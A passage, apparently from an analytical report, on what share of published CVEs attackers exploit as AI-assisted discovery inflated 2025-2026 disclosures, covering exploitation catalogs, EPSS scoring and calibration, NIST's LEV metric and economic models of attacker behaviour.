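| First half of 2025 | 194 | 23,590 | 0.82% |
| First half of 2026 | About 200 | 34,903 | 0.57% |

This is stronger evidence of a falling share than the period ratio, because each group had almost the same follow-up time. The 2026 figure may still grow as late reports of early attacks come in. It would have to reach about 287 to match the 2025 share.

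The result also depends on the baseline. Subtracting 194 from 334 leaves about 140 flaws for the second half of 2025, or 0.58% of the CVEs published in that half-year. On that estimate, early exploitation rose by about 40% from then to the first half of 2026, in line with the number of CVEs published, and the share exploited had already fallen before AI pushed up that number. The estimate is fragile because the 334 flaws are counted by when exploitation appeared and the 194 by when the CVE was published. It is still a reason not to read "steady" as proof that attackers ignored the new flaws.

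### Why older research found 5% to 6%

Older research that relied on sensors put the exploited share at about 5% to 6%, several times higher than today's catalogs suggest. The catalogs also differ a great deal among themselves. For 2025, with 48,150 published CVEs in the denominator each time, the results are:

| Numerator for 2025 | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's count | 127 | 0.3% |
| CISA's additions | 245 | 0.5% |
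| VulnCheck's additions with 2025 CVE numbers | About 422 | 0.9% |
| All of VulnCheck's additions | 884 | 1.8% |

Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* put the exploited share of disclosed flaws at "well under 1%" and listed the additions to CISA's catalog alongside it. The estimate is correct for CISA's catalog but too low for VulnCheck's.

Follow-up time explains some, but not most, of the gap between the catalogs and the older research, which drew on many years of attack records. At the rates of early 2026, four years of follow-up would raise VulnCheck's share to only about 1.7%. The denominator has also changed. VulnCheck's share was 2.7% as recently as late 2023, when far fewer CVEs were being published.

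The rest of the gap probably comes from what counts as exploitation. Sensors record both failed and successful attempts, while catalogs rely on reports, and many attempts against obscure or old products are never reported. The sensor figure of 5% to 6% is therefore closer to the share of flaws that somebody tries to exploit, and the catalog figure of 1% to 2% is closer to the share for which somebody publishes evidence of exploitation. Neither figure measures the share that leads to a successful break-in, which is likely to be lower than the sensor figure.

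### After 100,000 CVEs

CVE publication accelerated after June 2026. Epoch AI counted 4,275 CVEs in January, 7,815 in June and 17,223 in November. Trend Micro had projected about 66,000 for the whole year, and the total passed that in September.

When VulnCheck's count of disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on November 13, the company put the exploited share at about 1.4%, the same as in the first half of the year. The total was much larger than in 2025, so the number of exploited flaws rose even at that share. Cornelißen, citing The Register, gave VulnCheck's number as 1,363, which is 1.36% of 100,222. With seven weeks of the year left, that was already 54% more than the 884 in all of 2025.

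The year's total of disclosed flaws is a little uncertain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put it at 93,450 on November 9. Reaching 100,222 four days later would have required nearly three times the month's average daily rate. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the total reached that level around November 20. Using the lower total barely changes the share, because 1,363 divided by 93,450 is still only 1.5%.

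The count of exploited flaws is the bigger problem. VulnCheck had counted 495 by the end of June, so a total of 1,363 means 868 more in four and a half months, or about 195 a month, compared with 83 in the first half of the year. If the figures are comparable, the monthly rate more than doubled after June and almost kept up with the growth in CVEs, which would make the steady 1.4% share worse news than the falling share of the first half.

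Other counts don't show a jump of that size. Zero Day Clock, which includes VulnCheck's catalog, had 674 listings for the first eight months of 2026. Reaching 1,363 by November 13 would have taken another 689 in two and a half months. CISA's additions rose from 24 a month in the first half of the year to about 36 a month from July to late November, by KBY Technologies' count. The ratio of CISA's additions to published CVEs fell from 0.42% to about 0.26%.

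One possible explanation is that VulnCheck counted different things. The 884 and the 495 are flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in the period. The 1,363 may be all the flaws VulnCheck added to its catalog in 2026, including old ones with old evidence of exploitation. If the first kind of count had grown after June at the same rate as CISA's additions, it would have reached about 1,040 by mid-November, or 1.0% of published CVEs.

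So the implication holds for VulnCheck's catalog as the company described it, but the comparison with 884 is unreliable until VulnCheck publishes a breakdown for the second half of the year. A forecaster using these figures in December 2026 would do better to use a range of 1.0% to 1.4% than 1.4% alone.

### What else moves the denominator

No single program did much of the AI-assisted searching behind the year's growth in CVEs. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November 9, about 0.5% of the year's total. Cornelißen attributed the other AI-assisted finds to the many researchers and companies that search code with AI tools.

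The additional flaws don't look minor, judging by their severity ratings. In Epoch AI's data, 48% of the CVEs published in January 2026 had a high or critical severity score, compared with 46% of those published in November. If most of the additional flaws were trivial, that share would probably have fallen much more, although changes in who assigns the scores make the comparison imperfect.

Other causes have little to do with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from the organization that manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, listed several:

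- Organizations that issue CVEs have been clearing backlogs, so some of the new records describe older discoveries.
- More projects publish security advisories through GitHub, the code-hosting service.
- There is simply more software, and many open-source projects are getting sustained attention for the first time.

New CVE issuers can raise or lower the exploited share. Linux began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024 and assigned them to thousands of bug fixes that its developers had carried over to older versions. Epoch AI links this to the high CVE totals of 2024 and 2025. If attackers use few of those bugs, the new records lower the exploited share even if Linux's security hasn't changed.

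The surge in CVEs for WordPress plugins since 2024 may have raised the share of disclosed flaws that are exploited. It added to the counts of both exploited and disclosed flaws, which raises the share if attackers exploit plugin flaws more often than the average flaw.

Some flaws are given CVEs because they were attacked. VulnCheck issued the CVEs for 81 of the 884 exploited flaws of 2025 and for 34 of the 495 in the first half of 2026. A company that looks for attacks and then issues CVEs for the flaws they used will have a high exploited share among its own CVEs. An AI tool that searches source code, by contrast, finds flaws that may never have been attacked.

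The denominator could also shrink. Talos expects AI-assisted discoveries to peak once the models have worked through old code and developers routinely check new code before release. It cites the precedent of format string flaws, a type of coding error that researchers recognized in 2000. Discoveries climbed until 2005 and then declined. If Talos is right, the period ratio could rise again with no change in attackers' behavior, because attackers would still be using flaws from the boom while fewer new CVEs came out.

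### The case against dividing

Zero Day Clock reports published CVEs and exploited flaws as separate counts, never as a ratio. Its main reason is its view that wider issuing of CVEs inflated only the count of published CVEs, so a falling ratio could simply reflect better record-keeping. The site shows each count as a running total and compares it with the total at the same date in earlier years.

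The plugin records are evidence against that view, but the broader warning is sound. A period ratio also counts CVEs by the date they were published and exploited flaws by the date a catalog listed them, so it mixes flaws from different years. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide to whether attackers are becoming busier, and dividing it by the number of published CVEs only makes the answer less clear.

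Some questions do need a ratio. A hospital that receives notice of 500 new flaws needs some idea of how many of them attackers will use, and so does anyone trying to judge an AI company's list of discoveries. They can't get that from two separate totals. Zero Day Clock itself publishes a ratio in its 90-day chart, the number of flaws attacked per 10,000 published, but that ratio follows the same flaws from publication and gives every group the same amount of time.

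A usable ratio therefore needs to come with its catalog, the period in which the CVEs were published, the follow-up time and the date of the count. For example, about 0.6% of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days in VulnCheck's catalog, as of late July. At that rate, about 57 of 10,000 newly published CVEs that resemble the average would be exploited in the first month. The age-by-age estimate gives about 170 within four years. Both numbers would change if the 10,000 came from a source whose flaws are more or less useful to attackers than the average.

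## Scoring which flaws are likely to be exploited

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published CVE its own probability of being exploited in the next 30 days. Unlike an average share, these scores help identify which flaws in a batch attackers are likely to use. They are free and updated daily. Adding up the scores for a batch gives an estimate of how many of its flaws attackers will try to use, but the scores are least reliable for newly published flaws.

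### The 2019 formula

EPSS began as a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, fitted it to 25,159 CVEs published between June 2016 and June 2018. Attackers had exploited 921 of them, or 3.7%, within 12 months of publication. The formula estimated the probability of this from 16 facts about each flaw:

- whether the product came from one of seven large suppliers, such as Microsoft (seven facts)
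- whether anyone had published exploit code, and whether an attack toolkit included it (two facts)
- what kind of flaw it was, for example whether it let an attacker run code (six facts)
- how many web pages the CVE record cited (one fact)

Each fact adds points to a total, x, or subtracts them. The total then converts to a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Every flaw starts with a score of −6.18. If a flaw lets a remote attacker run code, its record cites three web pages, and the product's supplier is not one of the seven in the model, the published weights raise the score to about −3.98, which is a 1.8% probability of exploitation. If someone publishes proof-of-concept code, the score rises by 1.5 and the probability becomes 7.7%. For the same flaw in a Microsoft product, the probability is 18% without published code and 49% with it. Later versions also use published exploit code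 as an input, which could become a problem as AI makes such code easy to write.

### How a daily score is made

Version 2, in 2022, replaced the spreadsheet with a central model and shortened the forecast from 12 months to 30 days, because security teams mostly plan for their next round of patching. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, described version 3 in detail. It works in four steps:

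1. **Collect records of attacks.** Four organizations, Fortinet, AlienVault, Shadowserver and GreyNoise, supply data from honeypots and intrusion-detection sensors. Any recorded attempt counts as exploitation, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. The records from July 2016 to December 2022 contain 6.4 million observations. Each is a CVE and a day on which a sensor recorded an attempt to exploit it, so a thousand attempts on the same flaw in one day count once.
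2. **Describe every flaw.** The model uses 1,477 inputs. Most are simple labels: 1,096 for suppliers, 188 for types of coding weakness and 147 for phrases in the CVE description. Others cover the flaw's age, its severity values, published exploit code, mentions on Twitter, and listings in security-testing tools and in CISA's catalog.
3. **Train the model.** A program called XGBoost builds decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions about a flaw. Each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. Version 3 learned from a year of data which combinations of inputs tended to come before attacks.
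4. **Score every CVE daily.** The model applies what it learned to the latest inputs and produces a probability between 0 and 1 that a sensor will record an attempt in the next 30 days.

The model is trained to predict the sensor records, but its inputs don't include a flaw's own attack history. A flaw that attackers are known to be using can therefore have a low score. When there is evidence that a flaw is being exploited, FIRST, which publishes the scores, advises people to rely on that evidence over the score.

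Version 4 of EPSS came out in March 2025. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the new version added records of malware and detections on individual computers, and its data showed attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month. Version 3 had become slightly less accurate over its two years of use.

Version 5 of EPSS was released on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* says the company produces the scores that FIRST publishes. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reported that version 5 scored 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data from May 2026. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. Version 3 scored 0.78 on what appears to be the same measure, but it was tested in December 2022 against a narrower set of attack records, so its higher score doesn't show that the newer models are worse.

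### Coverage and efficiency

A security team can turn the probabilities into a rule, such as "patch everything that scores above 10%." Two numbers describe how well a rule works. Coverage is the fraction of exploited flaws that the rule flags, and efficiency is the fraction of flagged flaws that attackers exploit. Statisticians call them recall and precision. Here is an invented example with 1,000 flaws:

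| | Exploited in the next 30 days | Not exploited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The rule's coverage is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and its efficiency is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. Flagging more flaws usually raises coverage and lowers efficiency. A third measure, effort, is the share of all flaws that the rule flags, which is 5% here.

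To compare version 3 with other rules, Jacobs and colleagues took every CVE's status on December 1, 2022 and checked which CVEs the sensors detected attacks on over the next 30 days. The efficiency figures marked "about" are calculated from their other numbers.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (CVSS) of 7.0 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | About 6% |
| Severity of 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
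| Listed in CISA's catalog | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Exploit in Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit | About 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% | About 46% |
| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |

EPSS caught as many exploited flaws as the "high or critical severity" rule while flagging about an eighth as many CVEs. Empirical Security found a similar result for EPSS version 4. When each method caught about 75% of exploited flaws, the severity rule flagged 50.7% of CVEs and EPSS flagged 6%.

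CISA's catalog looks poor in this test because the sensors recorded attempts on nearly 8,000 flaws that month, while the catalog listed fewer than 900. The ranking reverses under a different definition of exploitation. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) studied 28,377 CVEs published from April 2022 to April 2023 and counted a flaw as exploited only if a public report from a security company described attacks on it, which left 90 flaws.

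| Rule | Coverage, sensor records | Coverage, company reports | Efficiency, sensor records | Efficiency, company reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in CISA's catalog | 5.9% | 86.7% | 53.2% | 74.3% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 82% | 48.9% | About 46% | 4.9% |

CISA had an advantage in the second test because it reads many of the same public reports. The test also used scores and listings from April 30, 2023, the end of the period, so it measured how well each rule identified flaws that attackers had mostly already exploited. But the contrast shows that EPSS is much better at predicting sensor detections than at predicting the attacks that security companies write about.

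The sensor-based results are also limited because most of the flaws EPSS predicted correctly were probably old ones that attackers had been trying to exploit for months or years. Over six and a half years the sensors recorded attempts on 12,243 flaws, and almost 8,000 of those saw attempts in December 2022 alone. Predicting that such attempts will continue helps a company decide what to patch, but it is much weaker evidence of how well EPSS does with a flaw published last week, which is usually what we want to know about a flaw found by AI.

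### Why a forecaster needs calibration

Deciding what to patch first mainly requires ranking the flaws correctly, but estimating how many flaws attackers will exploit requires calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if attackers exploit about 10% of the flaws it scores at 10%, about 1% of those it scores at 1%, and so on.

If a mistake halved every EPSS score, the ranking wouldn't change, so a team that patches the top 500 flaws would still patch the same ones. But a forecaster who adds up the scores to estimate how many flaws will be exploited would get half the right number.

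Jacobs and colleagues checked calibration by grouping flaws with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share exploited. The two matched closely on their chart. They also reported a Brier score of 0.0162. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the flaw was exploited, 0 if it wasn't), so lower is better.

EPSS's Brier score of 0.0162 is low partly because exploitation is rare. About 4.1% of CVEs were attacked during the test month, so giving every CVE a probability of 4.1% would have produced a score of about 0.039. EPSS's score was 58% lower, which is a substantial improvement. The Brier score also depends on how well a model separates exploited flaws from the rest, so the chart is better evidence of calibration.

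A model can also be calibrated overall but wrong about particular groups, for example if its scores are too low for new flaws and too high for old ones. The published results for version 3 cover all CVEs together. Empirical Security said it had refined the calibration of version 5, but its announcement gave no calibration figures.

### Combining the scores of many flaws

To estimate how many flaws in a batch attackers will exploit, add up the probabilities:

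expected number = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

To estimate the chance that they will exploit at least one, multiply the chances that each flaw escapes and subtract the result from 1:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Suppose an AI tool has found five flaws, now published, with scores of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The expected number exploited in the next 30 days is 0.58. The chance of at least one is:

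1 − (0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.50

The sum is valid however the flaws are related, as long as the scores are calibrated. The second formula also assumes independence, meaning that the exploitation of one flaw doesn't change the chance that another is exploited. That often isn't true. If all five flaws are in the same product, a criminal group interested in it may try them all. If attackers use the less likely flaws only when they also use the most likely one, the chance that at least one is exploited falls to 40%, the lowest it can be. If they never use more than one, it rises to 58%, the highest it can be.

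Whether flaws are exploited independently of each other matters more for large batches. For 1,000 flaws that each score 0.5%, the expected number exploited is 5. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is exploited is over 99%, and the number exploited will be between 2 and 9 about 93% of the time. If attackers tend to use these flaws in groups, the expected number is still 5, but it becomes more likely that none are exploited and also more likely that 20 are.

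Jacobs and colleagues suggested using the second formula to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit at least one of the flaws on a particular computer or network. But each flaw's score is the chance that a sensor somewhere in the world will record an attempt to exploit that flaw, so a result of 50% doesn't mean that a company has a 50% chance of being attacked, let alone hacked.

The sum also can't be compared directly with a catalog's count. A random ranking scores about 0.025 on Empirical Security's measure, which suggests that attackers try to exploit about 2.5% of the 318,000 scored CVEs, or roughly 8,000, in a 30-day period. That is far more than VulnCheck's 83 newly exploited flaws a month, partly because the sensors count a flaw again in every month that attackers keep trying it. A forecast of catalog additions therefore needs a separate estimate of how often flaws with a given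 score are later added.

### Looking back with the NIST metric

EPSS looks ahead 30 days. NIST published a way to use old scores to estimate whether attackers have already exploited a flaw. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, divided the time since a flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day windows and took the score from the first day of each one:

LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

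LEV stands for "likely exploited vulnerabilities." If the last 30-day window is incomplete, LEV scales its score by the fraction of the window covered, so the score for a 21-day window is multiplied by 21/30.

One worked example is a flaw in SupportCandy, a WordPress plugin. Its scores were close to zero for three windows, peaked at 0.16 in January 2024 and then stayed around 0.05. Multiplying across all 20 windows still gives a LEV of 0.70, meaning a 70% chance that someone had observed exploitation by December 2024.

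Mell and Spring proposed several uses for the metric. The sum of the LEV values estimates how many flaws attackers have exploited so far, and comparing it with the number of flaws in a catalog gives a rough idea of how many the catalog misses. A security team could also rank flaws by the highest of three numbers: the flaw's current EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is in a catalog.

LEV can't replace a catalog of exploited flaws, because even a list of every flaw with a LEV above 0.1 would include no more than 60% of CISA's catalog. So many flaws have very low values that attackers exploit a good number of them, and LEV can't be used to identify which ones. Mell and Spring also stated that the metric's margin of error is unknown, because testing it would require exploitation data that isn't public.

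LEV was meant to be a lower bound because EPSS doesn't account for past attacks and so scores already exploited flaws too low. But LEV's formula multiplies the probabilities that a flaw not yet exploited stays unexploited. EPSS tends to score those flaws too high, because the similar flaws it was trained on included some already under attack.

The error can be large. Suppose there are 100 flaws that the model cannot distinguish, and attackers use the same five every month and never the other 95. A score of 5% for each flaw is perfectly calibrated, because five out of 100 are attacked each month. But after 20 monthly windows, the formula gives each flaw a LEV of 64%, which implies 64 exploited flaws when the real number is still five.

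Actual attackers do move on to new flaws, so the error is probably smaller than that. The sensor data still suggests a lot of repetition from month to month, and NIST's totals vary in a way that should make a forecaster cautious:

| CVEs published since | Number of CVEs | Expected exploited by January 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 (version 3 scores only) | 66,125 | 1,006 | 1.5% |
| February 2022 (versions 2 and 3) | 94,440 | 4,410 | 4.7% |
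| Earliest records | 273,979 | 39,925 | 14.6% |

Subtracting the first row from the second leaves 28,315 CVEs from about 13 months, with an expected share of 12%. One extra year of exposure is unlikely to have raised the share from 1.5% to 12%. The less accurate scores from version 2 probably explain much of the difference. The total of 39,925 is also more than three times the 12,243 exploited flaws that the sensors had recorded by the end of 2022.

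The same problem affects attempts to stretch a 30-day score into a yearly one. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, assumed that each flaw's score would stay constant for a year and used this formula:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365/30)

The median for the 113 flaws they studied rose from 3% to 35%. They called the assumption naive. A forecaster who needs a yearly figure would do better to start from exploitation observed over a year, as in the age-by-age estimate for VulnCheck's catalog.

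### Where EPSS falls short

EPSS can score a flaw only once it has a published CVE. In 2022, CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, pointed out that EPSS is therefore of little use to most software suppliers and bug-bounty programs, which have to judge flaws before publication. An AI company with 10,000 unpublished findings has the same problem. EPSS also gives no warning of attacks that start on or before the day of publication, as happened with 23% of the flaws VulnCheck recorded as newly exploited in the first half of 2026.

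Flaws are also hard to score in the first days after publication. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) looked up scores for 600 flaws in Microsoft's monthly releases from April to July 2024. On July 9, the day of the last release, 142 of the flaws had no score yet. A new flaw's first score is often low because exploit code and online discussion haven't appeared. The SupportCandy flaw's score took about three months to reach 5%.

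Some of EPSS's inputs may appear only because attacks have begun, such as a listing in CISA's catalog or online discussion prompted by news of an attack. A high score after an attack is therefore weak evidence that EPSS predicted it. A fair test has to use scores from before the first known attack.

Koscinski and colleagues tried to do this for all 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalog, using the score from the start of each month until CISA listed the flaw:

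| Highest EPSS score before listing | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 244 | 19.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 102 | 8.3% |
| No score at all | 275 | 22.4% |

They correctly concluded that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation with high confidence, but a threshold of 0.5 is a strict test. In the trial of version 3, a threshold of 0.088 caught 82% of the flaws that sensors detected being attacked. Low scores on exploited flaws aren't necessarily mistakes. If 30,000 flaws each have a 0.5% chance of being exploited, attackers should exploit about 150 of them, and those will look like misses even though their scores were accurate.

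The dates are also a problem, because monthly scores can miss a sudden rise and CISA can list a flaw long after attacks began. For the old flaws CISA added when it opened the catalog in 2021, the study had only a few months of earlier EPSS scores. Some of these flaws are among the 22.4% with no score, so that figure isn't a reliable estimate of how many of today's exploited flaws EPSS would miss. The study is better evidence that a low score doesn't make a flaw safe to ignore.

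Outsiders can't easily settle these questions because the records of attacks belong to the companies that collect them. Anyone can download current and past EPSS scores, but Koscinski and colleagues noted that FIRST doesn't release the underlying data or the model. An independent test therefore has to use a catalog or public reports, which cover different attacks from the ones EPSS predicts.

Most of the sensors watch network traffic at the edge of an organization. Jacobs and colleagues warned that such sensors are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices, cars and industrial equipment. A low score for a flaw in a hospital's infusion pump may therefore mean only that few sensors would detect an attack on it.

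### Disagreement with other scoring systems

Koscinski and colleagues also compared EPSS with CVSS, the Exploitability Index, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) on the Microsoft flaws. The Exploitability Index uses machine learning to rate a flaw based on its description and the product's history. In SSVC, the answers to a series of questions determine the recommended action, from "Track" to "Act."

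Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. EPSS put four flaws in its top three score bands, while CVSS put more than half of the 600 there. Thirteen of the 600 were in CISA's catalog of known exploited flaws. CVSS gave 12 of them at least 7 out of 10, while EPSS scored nine below 0.1, scored one above 0.7 and had no score for three. The high CVSS scores are weak evidence that CVSS predicts exploitation better, because it also gave high scores to most of the other flaws.

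Hellsten and colleagues made a similar comparison in September 2026 for a power company's network. They reconstructed the kind of network that hackers attacked in Ukraine in 2015, when up to 225,000 customers lost electricity, and listed 592 CVEs in its software. For the 113 flaws with complete scores, they calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that two systems put the flaws in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

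The one-year version of EPSS had a correlation of 0.77 with IronMiner, a private score that Lockheed Martin bases on threat intelligence. Both agreed only moderately with CVSS, and SSVC agreed weakly with all the others. IronMiner's makers trained it to recognize flaws in CISA's catalog, so it makes sense that it resembles EPSS, which is also built around exploitation. The study didn't check which of the flaws attackers went on to use, so it can't show which system is most accurate.

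Most disagreement between these systems is expected, because they measure different things. CVSS estimates how bad exploitation could be, EPSS how likely an attempt is, and SSVC how urgently an organization should act. An average of the three would be hard to interpret as a forecast of attacks. It makes more sense to use EPSS for the chance of an attempt and consider severity later, when estimating damage.

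### Whether AI breaks the calibration

EPSS learned from flaws that people mostly found and from exploits that people mostly wrote. AI has changed both, and the effects on the scores could go in either direction:

- **More published exploit code.** Writing an exploit used to take skilled work, so publishing one suggested that somebody thought the flaw was worth the trouble. In the 2019 data, attackers exploited 16.5% of flaws with published proof-of-concept code, compared with 3.7% overall. If an AI tool produces a proof of concept for every flaw it finds, the code is weaker evidence of an attack to come, and the scores will be too high until the model adjusts.
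- **More private exploit code.** Attackers who use AI to write their own exploits don't need to wait for someone to publish one. Scores for flaws without public code would then be too low.
- **Different flaws.** AI tools can search neglected software that few people run. A flaw there may have the same severity and description as one in a popular product and much less appeal to attackers. The model has inputs for suppliers, but it learns little about a supplier with only a handful of earlier CVEs.
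- **Missing detections.** If flaws come out faster than security companies can write detection rules, the sensors will miss more attacks. The scores could look calibrated against the sensor records while real exploitation runs higher.

Retraining can correct some of this, but only after enough new attacks appear in the records. Version 3 lost a little accuracy over two years even without a surge like the one in 2026.

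Empirical Security (2026) said in a press release that it had trained version 5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind," referring to Anthropic's model. The new version is also better at recognizing which published exploit code indicates a real risk. But the reported 23% improvement is for all CVEs, with no separate result for flaws found by AI. The test data dates from May 4, before the steepest part of the surge in CVEs.

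The two 2025 studies can't fill the gap because their samples of flaws come from 2022 to 2024. To test this directly, researchers could take CVEs credited to AI tools, record each one's score a fixed number of days after publication, and add up the scores. Thirty days later, they would compare the total with the number of those flaws that the sensors detected under attack. They would then repeat the test for flaws found by people and published in the same weeks.

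Such a test needs a large sample. If the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic had an average score of 0.5%, the expected number exploited in 30 days would be about 2, and there would be an 11% chance of seeing none even if the scores were exactly right. With 5,000 flaws and the same average score, the expected number would be 25. If the scores were twice as high as they should be, only about 12 or 13 would be exploited, too few to attribute to chance if the flaws were independent. There are probably enough AI-assisted discoveries by now, but CVE records would have to identify them reliably, and the companies with the sensor data would have to run the test or share the results.

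## What makes attackers use one flaw and ignore another

Most flaws go unused because exploiting them would cost more than it earns, or because attackers already have an easier way in. EPSS reflects the results of these decisions but not the reasons for them. The reasons matter for forecasting because AI mainly lowers the cost of writing the exploit and leaves several other costs in place.

For a criminal who wants money, the calculation is roughly:

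expected profit = reachable systems × share compromised × earnings per system − cost of the exploit − cost of running the attack − cost of detection

A system is reachable if it runs an unpatched version of the software and the attacker can connect to it. The share compromised depends on how reliably the exploit works. Earnings depend on the access the exploit gives. Control of a company's firewall could lead to a large ransom, while a flaw that only crashes a server is hard to make money from. Attackers who are detected usually lose targets rather than get arrested. Once defenders notice an exploit, they write rules to block it, and it stops working against many of the remaining systems.

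Attackers weigh even a profitable flaw against other ways of getting in. An attacker with a stolen password can log in without exploiting a flaw. Deception also works well. In the second quarter of 2026, 31.8% of the incidents Rapid7 handled involved deceptive messages on services such as Microsoft Teams, or tricks such as ClickFix, which uses a fake error message or CAPTCHA to persuade people to run malicious commands themselves.

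### The work-averse attacker

Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, proposed that attackers don't build a new exploit while an old one still works well enough. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, developed this into a fuller theory of mass attackers, who go after large numbers of low-value targets. In the model, an attacker pays a large cost up front to build an exploit and then almost nothing to keep using it. The number of vulnerable machines shrinks as people patch:

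N(t) = N × θ × e^(−λt)

N is the number of target machines, θ is the fraction with the flaw, and λ is the patching rate. Patching 90% of vulnerable machines can take more than six months. At that pace, the number of vulnerable machines halves about every 55 days, so a flaw present on a million machines would remain on 100,000 after six months and 10,000 after a year. Attackers can therefore keep profiting from an old exploit for a long time.

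The model's solution for how long an attacker waits before adding a new exploit is:

T = (1/δ) × ln(C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ))

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per machine, M is the number of extra machines the exploit would reach, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer if the exploit costs more or reaches fewer new machines. If the new flaw is in the same software version as the old one, M is zero, because the attacker can already get into those machines. Mass attackers should therefore use one flaw per version and ignore the rest.

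If the exploit costs nothing, the attacker has no reason to wait. Allodi and colleagues treat this as the special case of an "all-powerful" attacker, who may use any flaw at any time. Much security advice assumes all attackers are like this.

They tested the model on records that the security company Symantec had collected by July 2013, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. Each of the 2.3 million observations paired an attack with a later one on a similar system. In all four software categories, the most common pair was two attacks on the same flaw. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. The 2015 version of the work estimated the typical life of an exploit at two years.

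The model also predicted that the rarest pair of attacks would be two that target different flaws in the same version. The results for servers were unclear, and those for Internet Explorer seemed to contradict the prediction. One pair of flaws caused the Internet Explorer result. The exploit code for the second flaw was essentially a copy of the code for the first with the variables renamed, so it took almost no work to make, and attackers used both.

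That pair is the closest example in this data to a world where AI writes exploits at almost no cost. A more recent case looks similar. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* (2026) described four flaws in Microsoft SharePoint, two of them variants of the other two. Attackers used all four and initially compromised more than 400 organizations.

The model's best-known data is over a decade old, and its statistical version explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Another possible explanation is that very few people could write reliable exploits, and they were already working at capacity. Allodi and colleagues thought this less likely because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they couldn't rule it out with their data. If a shortage of skill was holding attackers back, AI that makes exploits easier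 to write could lead to many more exploited flaws. The effect should be smaller if attackers were content with the exploits they had.

### What exploited flaws have in common

The Microsoft study *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, November 2026) found that attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of CVEs. It advised defenders to consider how likely exploitation is, how exposed the system is, and how far the damage could spread.

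*Anatomy of the KEV Catalog*, by the network security company Aviatrix, gives a more detailed profile. It covers all 1,612 flaws in CISA's catalog as of June 5, 2026.

| Trait | Share of the catalog |
|---|---|
| Attackers can exploit it over a network | 72.8% |
| It requires no login | 71.3% |
| It requires no click or other action by a user | 73.1% |
| It requires no unusual conditions | 93.9% |
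| All four | 41.6% |

Among the 325 flaws with known links to ransomware, 54.2% had all four traits. Among all flaws, the share with all four was 38% to 40% for those added in each year from 2021 to 2023, and 45% to 50% for those added in each year since 2024.

To work out from these percentages how much each trait raises the chance of exploitation, we would also need to know how common the trait is among flaws that attackers ignore. For example, if 90% of all CVEs required no unusual conditions, the 93.9% rate among exploited flaws would be weak evidence that this trait makes exploitation more likely.

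*99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone* (Heaton, 2026), an analysis for a small consultancy, matched 400,837 flaws against 1,733 known to be exploited. Of the flaws with a severity score of 9.0 or more, 1.2% had been exploited, about 2.7 times the 0.43% rate for all flaws. That ratio may be too high, because Heaton used current scores, and analysts often raise a flaw's score after publication. One in nine exploited flaws scored below 7.0.

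Rapid7 found that 62% of the flaws exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no user interaction, up from 53% a year earlier. If the 62% refers to the 40 newly exploited flaws Rapid7 counted that quarter, it represents about 25 flaws. With numbers this small, the nine-point rise could easily be chance.

Attackers also use flaws that are less than critical and that they cannot reach from the internet. Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026) listed two flaws that Microsoft had marked as exploited. Both scored 7.8, and both were privilege escalations, which turn limited access to a computer into fuller control. An intruder who got in by deceiving an employee might need such a flaw to gain that control. About a quarter of the flaws in CISA's catalog require this kind of local access.

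Attackers also prefer flaws they can exploit reliably. Microsoft labels a flaw "exploitation more likely" if attackers could write an exploit that works consistently and have used that type of flaw before.

### Websites and edge devices

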